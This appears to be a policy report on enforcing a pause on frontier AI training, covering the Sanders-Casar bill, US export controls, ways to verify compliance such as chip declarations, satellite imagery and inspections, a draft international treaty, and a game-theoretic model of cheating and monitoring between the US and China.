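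The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said existing models could already automate research, and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw today's leading models. If a court agreed, companies would have to withdraw products that people already use, which FLI had avoided asking for. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that leaves open whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 would be legal.

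According to the sponsors' summary, it would be American policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and restrict exports to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. The summary describes no separate penalty for foreign laboratories. The ban on funding could affect American investors in those laboratories, but courts presume that an American statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly states otherwise. Even if Congress did, prosecutors would have trouble bringing the head of a Chinese company to trial, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

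Some of the bill's critics therefore raised the same objection as the letter's critics. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that the ban would give China an advantage without removing the risks. Casar's reply to people who wanted an international agreement first was that no other industry gets to set its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason to regulate American companies, but it does not answer the concern about Chinese ones.

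*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and hoped some Republicans might support it.

Sanders had tried a different approach in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Inspectors can see a building site more easily than a training run, but companies could keep training in the data centres they already had. The bill puts more pressure on other countries than the later bill appears to. It would ban exports of advanced chips to any country without comparable safety laws, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY)*, a forum post about it.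 The ban might apply even to close allies.

### Reach abroad

American export law can affect companies that have never operated in the United States. It covers services, technology and information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026). In the simplest case, Nvidia has needed a licence since October 2022 to sell many of its chips to Chinese customers.

The foreign direct product rule extends this control to goods made elsewhere. If a foreign factory uses certain American technology, software or equipment, the department can require a licence for what the factory makes, even if the product never enters the United States. The department used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making Huawei's advanced chips. In November 2024, after a TSMC-made chip turned up in a Huawei AI processor, the department reportedly ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced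 chips to Chinese customers.

TSMC complied because it needed American equipment and American customers. The rule is much less effective against a company that needs neither. The United States has also relied on other governments to control their own exporters. Japan and the Netherlands, both home to important makers of chip equipment, introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

FLI had identified Chinese developers' use of rented chips as one of the gaps, and the restrictions of November 2026 covered such use in overseas data centres. If remote access is not an export, the Commerce Department has to regulate it by controlling the chips, for example by making a data centre's licence conditional on who may use it. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services through its sanctions on Russia, so it could perhaps forbid American providers to serve particular foreign laboratories. But the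 law behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a developer might argue that these include a model and its answers.

The US government can also restrict Americans who work abroad. Since 2022, they have needed a licence to support some advanced chipmaking in China. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence*, would prohibit Americans from advancing AI in China. A similar law during a US-only pause could deter some of the researchers Nora Belrose expected to emigrate, but not those who are citizens of other countries.

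Companies could try to avoid a moratorium by moving work to foreign subsidiaries. Google, for instance, could have moved work on Gemini to DeepMind's London headquarters, unless the law also covered foreign companies under American control. Congress can write such a law, and American sanctions on Cuba and Iran already bind foreign subsidiaries, but the host country may object. In 1965, the US Treasury tried to stop the French subsidiary of Fruehauf, an American manufacturer, from supplying trailers bound for China. A French court appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary and carry out the contract. Britain might tolerate an American order to pause training in London, but a British court would not have to enforce it.

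### Chips, data centres and published models

None of these powers would require an independent Chinese company to stop training. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell the company anything covered by American export rules. The listing may have slowed Zhipu down, but the company kept building models, and its GLM-5.1 overtook GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026.

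Chips made in China are even harder to control. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, arguing that Huawei had them made with American technology. The warning might deter a European bank or a Malaysian data centre that also wants American chips, but a Chinese laboratory using Ascend chips in China has much less to fear. American controls will seriously constrain China only while it makes too few chips of its own.

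American officials cannot enter a Chinese data centre and switch off chips that have already been delivered. Export rules may forbid the owners to resell them, and American companies can withhold repairs and software updates, but the chips can keep running. Smuggling also makes their number uncertain. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, mentions targeted controls on Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots as one way to replace an earlier system of worldwide limits. Such controls could reduce later deliveries, but a foreign developer that already had enough chips for its next training run could ignore them throughout a six-month pause.

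Once a developer has published a model's weights, they can't be recalled. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. American export rules generally exempt published software, and the Biden administration's short-lived controls on model weights, announced in January 2025, also exempted published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. Chips are the most obvious such point, since a developer needs many of them to train a stronger model from a published one.

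By 2026, most of the best open-weight models were Chinese, so American limits on publication would have done little to hold China back. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development could instead lead the rest of the world to adopt Chinese models. The government could try to keep Chinese models out of the American market. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, has described sanctions as "on the table", but more than 230 technology companies and organisations have joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Sanctions could stop American cloud companies from hosting a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot would lose some American users, but it could keep training a successor in China, and people elsewhere could keep downloading Kimi K3.

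## How compliance could be checked across borders

American law cannot stop a laboratory in China from training a model, so under a joint pause Washington would have to rely on Beijing to stop it, and then check whether Beijing had done so. Chinese officials would need the same assurance about OpenAI and Google. FLI's letter did not specify how to check compliance, but researchers have since worked out a fairly standard procedure. Each government declares its AI chips and data centres, and other governments check the declaration against production and sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Inspectors then visit the sites, and logs or monitoring devices show what the owners have used the chips for.

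Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed these methods for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They concluded that, with strong political will, countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon. Most of the technical methods still need years of development, but physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. Governments that want an agreement quickly therefore have to accept more intrusive checks than they would if they waited.

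### Declaring chips and data centres

A declaration lists each site and the number and type of its chips. It can't detect cheating by itself, since a government that intended to cheat would leave its secret sites off the list. But it makes the problem more manageable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates checking how owners use declared chips from finding undeclared ones. A declaration also makes cheating easier to prove. If a satellite image shows a large data centre missing from the list, the government has broken the agreement, however its chips were used.

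Governments could already exchange declarations of where their AI chips are, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their strategic weapons under the 1991 START treaty. Declarations are less intrusive than inspections, but they would still reveal to a rival where a country keeps its most valuable computers, including military ones. China would also have to declare any smuggled American chips. It may have between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with a long commentary. Beijing might hesitate to admit to them while Washington was still prosecuting smugglers.

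### Production and sales records

Other governments can check the number of chips a country declares by adding up the chips it has made or bought. If the records show 500,000 chips and the country declares 400,000, it has to explain what happened to the other 100,000.

Tracking the most advanced chips is practical because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and that three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors at a small number of factories could follow each new chip from fabrication to its data centre.

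Chips already sold are harder to account for. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If they were all as fast as H100s, a million chips could form more than 160 clusters, each able to match GPT-4's estimated training compute in 100 days. Most of them are probably scattered among many buyers, but sales records cannot confirm this because they show who bought a chip, not where it is now.

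The records are also much more useful to Washington than to Beijing. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are all based in the United States or in places friendly to it, so American officials could reconstruct much of China's supply of foreign chips without Chinese help. They would know less about Huawei's chips, many of which come from Chinese factories. A fair system would have to open both supply chains to inspection, and companies would have to disclose their customers to foreign governments.

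### Satellite images and electricity use

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and have to get rid of the heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. In a small sample, it identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better than a program that relies on public images.

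A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the same kind of cooling equipment as many commercial buildings, and one with 100 can fit into a shipping container. A power company would notice a constant demand of 10 megawatts, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use that much, so electricity records alone don't reliably identify AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried seriously to hide a larger site, others could not rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to hide.

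Satellite imagery is the least intrusive check because it doesn't require permission from the country being photographed. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database, already uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power and computing capacity of the largest sites. The sites it had identified held only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, partly because it looked only for large sites. Epoch AI also acknowledges, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal which company is using the computers inside.

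These gaps matter more if the pause sets a lower compute limit. At the speeds assumed earlier for GPT-4, about 3,300 H100s could match its training compute in six months, and a satellite might miss a site of that size. A run as large as Grok 3's would take about 100,000 H100s for 100 days, which outsiders would be much more likely to notice. A pause at the 2026 frontier would therefore be easier to check by satellite than a pause at GPT-4's level.

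### Inspections

Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site, seal the equipment and install cameras to make sure nobody removes it. They can also visit suspicious buildings, where rows of servers would be obvious to anyone inside. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin such inspections immediately. However, inspectors have to know where to look, and a correct count of the chips does not show what they have been computing.

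Arms control offers many precedents. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. They did not need to go inside the factory because any missile had to leave through the gate. AI inspectors would need much closer access, because a trained model can leave a data centre through a cable.

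Governments may accept inspections in principle and still fail to agree on how many to allow. In talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, since neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

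### What the chips were doing

The hardest part is showing that a known data centre, which may be running chatbots for millions of customers, is not also training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which inspectors calculate how many operations the chips could have performed and subtract those they have verified. If the remainder is below the limit, the site cannot have exceeded the limit on its own.

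Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. In 90 days they could perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. To rule out a training run above the limit, inspectors would need to account for about a third of that capacity if the limit is GPT-4's estimated total of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but 97 per cent if it is 10<sup>24</sup>. They would also have to add up the unaccounted-for capacity at different sites, since developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several.

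There are several ways to verify the work that an owner declares:

- Inspectors can rerun a sample of it on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same results.
- Devices on the network cables can record the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors can measure power use, which gives a rough idea of how hard the chips are working.
- Security features inside the chips can keep a log of what they run.

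Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually provide strong evidence, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Trusting a log kept by a chip requires trusting the company that made the chip. Nobody has yet built the shared clusters that rerunning would require.

Limiting the connections between chips may be simpler. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chip answering a user's question in text sends out little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The owner could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and monitor the site, but they would not need to see any code.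 The method probably needs only small changes to existing technology.

Estimates for the more advanced devices vary. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) profiled a small group of engineers already developing such technology.

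Governments can already get evidence from people. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying as three separate ways to check compliance. A large secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. But the fewer people a project needs, and the more loyal they are, the less likely these methods are to work.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) recommends combining several methods, because each has gaps that others can cover. A six-month pause in 2023 would have had to rely on declarations, visits, satellites and informants, because the monitoring devices did not exist. That might have been enough for the few American companies near the limit, whose largest clusters were easy to identify, but it would have given much weaker assurance about an unknown project.

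### The security cost of letting a rival in

An inspector who can tell whether a company is training a forbidden model may also be able to learn how to train one. A frontier data centre holds the weights of the company's models, its customers' data and evidence of its methods. American companies would be admitting inspectors who worked for or reported to the Chinese government, and Chinese companies would face the same problem with American inspectors. Inspecting military and intelligence computers would be even more sensitive.

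A device that monitors the traffic between chips could also copy it. Baker and colleagues propose having both sides examine each device before installation and restricting what it can send out. Ideally, the other government would learn only whether the owner had kept to the limit. Rerunning work on a shared cluster could achieve this if the cluster were secure, but each side would have to trust hardware that the other could physically access.

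If security at American laboratories is still as weak as Jason Matheny suggested in 2023, inspections would add less to the risk of theft than they appear to, because a capable spy agency may already have other ways to get in. Inspections could still make theft easier, and they would also show a rival the exact layout of sites it might want to sabotage.

Checks made from outside the computers, such as satellite monitoring, sales records and limits on cables, reveal the fewest secrets about how a model works. They are better suited to a crude rule, such as a ban on all large training runs, than to one that allows some large runs after safety tests. A full halt may therefore be easier to verify without giving away secrets than the slower, supervised progress that Dario Amodei prefers.

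### The comparison with nuclear weapons

John Villasenor thought a pause would be much harder to monitor than a nuclear programme because computing power is easy to obtain and has what he called, in his Brookings article, an "essentially limitless list" of permitted uses.

He was mostly wrong about how easy it is to obtain computing power at the scale FLI wanted to stop. Chips for frontier training come from a supply chain that may be even more concentrated than the nuclear one, and large data centres are visible from space. To make such chips in secret, a country would have to build a huge, complex factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider infeasible for at least the next few years.

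It is harder to check how AI chips are being used than how uranium is being used. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Its inspectors can also measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a weapon. But an H100, a chip used for AI, looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering users' questions. Inspectors can track the chips much as they track uranium, but the methods for finding out what the chips are doing are mostly still in development.

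The comparison with uranium also gets weaker over time, because the number of chips needed for a given level of AI capability falls every year, while the amount of uranium in a bomb has not changed much in decades.

### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written the most detailed plan for combining these checks. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until it is safe, which they think could take decades. Their agreement is therefore much stricter than the pause FLI proposed, but like the pause, it would let people keep using existing models.

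The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and keep the rules up to date. The limits on training are:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
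| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit is about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Under it, Meta could have trained Llama 2 with supervision, but DeepSeek could not have trained R1. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list three more permissive proposals, one that would ban training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and two that would ban it above 10<sup>27</sup>.

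A developer planning a medium-sized run, between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could examine the partly trained model and stop the run if it showed worrying abilities. The body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the upper limit. Because either country's inspectors could refuse approval, each government could hold back the other's companies for commercial reasons.

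Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Large data centres would stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move them. Governments would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

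The limit of 16 is meant to make forbidden training impractically slow on chips that nobody monitors. The next table shows how long such training would take on clusters of different sizes, assuming they run at half their maximum speed in a fast, low-precision format. It also gives Scher and colleagues' schedule for registering the clusters and their view of how easily others could find them.

| Cluster (H100 equivalents) | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Registered by | Difficulty of finding it |
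|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could therefore break the upper limit in less than two weeks, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would find it. They rely on sales records, informants and inspections to detect such clusters. Their timetable is also inconsistent, because one article of the agreement gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest. Even 120 days would have taken up about two thirds of a six-month pause.

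### Inspecting suspects and dealing with violations

A member that suspected a secret project could request a "challenge inspection" at short notice. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and nobody could demand more than 20 such visits a year to any one country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each visit unanimously, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, gives the accused country no right to refuse. Their proposal partly makes up for the veto by letting the American and Chinese governments run their own intelligence operations and see everything the technical body collects. A refusal would also look suspicious, but other countries still wouldn't know what was in the building.

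A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A finding against it would again need unanimity, so the Council could not formally condemn either of its two founding members. After a finding, members could demand more monitoring, take away chips or impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as aggression. A member could also attack first and face a review afterwards.

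Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, and they would face the same threat of force if they tried to build superintelligence. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues included outsiders because they thought a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause by both countries might gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

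The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggests reaching it in stages. The two governments would start by issuing joint statements, researching verification and sharing limited information about their chips. They would then set up secure communications, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate binding limits and test the inspections only after taking these steps.

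By the end of 2026, the United States and China had taken a few of the early steps, including agreeing in September to set up an incident channel and a dialogue. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials a few days before that agreement and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examined what the two countries could learn from their past cooperation. None of this yet lets either government inspect a data centre in the other country.

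### Restrictions on research

FLI had predicted that better algorithms would weaken a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in three years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could produce a model that now takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's estimated total. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would by then need about 370, far too few for a satellite to find. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

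For this reason, the draft agreement would also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and improving AI chips. Governments would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a long halt last.

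A six-month pause could work without such restrictions. Six months of progress at the same rate would cut the compute needed by about 42 per cent, which would make the limit less effective but not useless.

Research is harder to monitor than training because it can take so little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips. The draft agreement would let anyone own twice that many chips without monitoring, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

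Scher lists 28 possible measures. Eight target secret projects, 12 target known organisations such as OpenAI, five would check how people use declared chips, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising against secret projects. Governments could offer rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for reports of financial crime. The commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for informants and their families might also help.

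For known organisations, Scher favours software that reads a company's code and reports only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors would not need to see the rest. Inspectors could also check large training runs for methods that nobody had published before the agreement. Someone could still invent a better method in secret, but they would risk being caught if they used it in the monitored data centres, which would hold most of the world's computing power.

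The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance the frontier, and most would probably obey a law that threatened them with prison. He guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. But a government could also use interviews, workplace surveillance and searches to suppress legitimate science or political opposition.

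These methods work best while people do the research. If AI systems can do most of it, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model, and far fewer employees might report it. Companies were already using AI for a growing share of their research in 2026. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem because they could run both the experiments and the AI researchers. A ban on research would have been easier to verify in 2023, when people still did most of the work, than it would be once AI did most of it.

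## What would keep countries in an agreement

In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. The next year, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then changed its mind. It left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspections had worked, but no government found an acceptable way to stop the programme.

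An AI pause could fail in the same way. If inspectors found a secret training run, the other country would have to respond before the run gave the cheater a decisive advantage, and the response would have to leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied. Otherwise a government might cheat even if it expected inspectors to find out.

### A game with two countries

Gan, whose formula for catch-up time applies to a leader that pauses alone, also models an agreement between a leader and a follower. Each chooses whether to pause or advance, and each outcome has a value to each country:

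| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These values rest on assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if they both pause or both advance, but a country that breaks out while the other pauses gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's total and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and breaking out while the other pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

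Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. So both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get from a joint pause.

Monitoring can change this. Suppose it produces findings at an average rate of m a month, and the compliant country has a response window of w months in which to act. If it learns of the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e<sup>−mw</sup>, so a breakout is worth on average

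1.0 + 2.2e<sup>−mw</sup>.

To deter cheating, the value of cheating must be no higher than 2.5, the value of complying. This requires mw, the monthly rate of findings multiplied by the window in months, to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, about 0.032 findings a month are enough. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

Such slow monitoring works because a government that cheated would gain an extra 0.7 if it succeeded but lose 1.5 if it failed. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to remove the incentive to cheat. But a government that broke out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Catching 90 per cent of breakouts in time would take about 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed to remove the incentive.

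Each country must also be willing to pay for the monitoring, which costs it 27m in the example, where m is the number of findings a month. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, the response window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months to deter a breakout. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

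### Why the window shrinks

During a pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The follower needs less time to catch up, so the leader has less time to respond:

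| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than do what deterrence requires. The agreement can fail this way even if no country has cheated and the leading country's advantage has not shrunk.

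That date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
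| The leader gets 55 per cent of strategic control instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the necessary window to 3.45 months, so the pause could begin. However, support would last only about five months under Gan's formula for such a follower.

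If Scott Alexander is right that China has about a tenth of America's computing power, the two countries are more evenly matched than the rivals in Gan's main example. Interpolating between Gan's results for rivals of different strengths suggests that support for a pause would end around month 6.

When countries have equally capable models, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so the agreement can hold only if a small lead is not enough to dominate a rival. If dominating a rival took a 12-month lead, both countries would support the pause until month 12.4, but they would never support it if six months were enough.

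### What the game leaves uncertain

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence on how much governments value survival or control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The direction of the result is more reliable, because more computing power makes a secret project faster whatever the payoffs are. Cheaper monitoring or a greater fear of catastrophe could offset that effect.

Even when the conditions for a pause hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country could do better by pausing alone. A government that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too, since if it paused, it could at best rejoin the race late. Monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government also has to believe that the other will comply.

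The threat to restart the race must also be believable. In the example it is, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances is worth only 0.6. But Gan also tried the much higher risks from the paper's own scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let its rival advance than restart the race, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to work, and both countries would support the agreement until month 10.4. A government that believes a race would be fatal therefore has good reason to want a pause but may be unable to enforce one by threatening to race.

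The game also treats a country as having lost once its rival overtakes it. In Gan's scenario, a follower that broke out on the first day of a three-year pause would overtake the waiting leader, yet the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Such a breakout would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for a military attack. The game's measure of the burden of monitoring omits the secrets that inspectors might learn, so it probably understates the burden of an agreement.

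### Trade measures

A treaty can also penalise countries that stay outside it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. It also banned imports from non-members of certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. As more countries joined, those that had stayed out to keep producing the chemicals had fewer places to sell them. Richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to substitutes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 197 members, none of which has used its right to leave.

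The obvious equivalent for AI is a ban on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, which Aaron Scher and colleagues included in their draft treaty. The ban would put strong pressure on countries that depend on imported chips, such as the United Arab Emirates.

China is a harder case because it makes some of its own chips and the United States already withholds many of the best ones. That leaves the United States with less to threaten China with, but it could offer to relax its chip controls if China joined. Doing so could make the agreement harder to keep, because more chips would bring China closer to the United States in computing power, which shortens the response window in Gan's model.

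Trade measures are also less useful against a member that cheats in secret. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. The six-year delay in discovering the violation was tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly, but in Gan's example, a secret AI project would have overtaken the leader within a year.

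### Inspections and the right to leave

The United States and the Soviet Union could not force each other to comply with arms control treaties. Each relied mainly on its ability to rebuild its own forces if the other cheated, which is also how the compliant country responds in the game. Gan cites a 1989 US government paper on verifying START, the treaty that later cut both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The paper distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

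Countries had more time to respond to violations of missile treaties than they would under an AI pause. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The Soviet government denied for six years that this was a violation, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely spend those years arguing because one unfinished radar did little to weaken its nuclear deterrent.

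Arms control is a better precedent than trade measures for an agreement between the United States and China, because neither can easily coerce the other. Trade measures are better suited to countries that depend on those two for chips. But START limited the missiles and bombers themselves, while a pause on training would let both countries keep building the data centres they would use to break it. To follow START more closely, they would also have to limit the number of chips.

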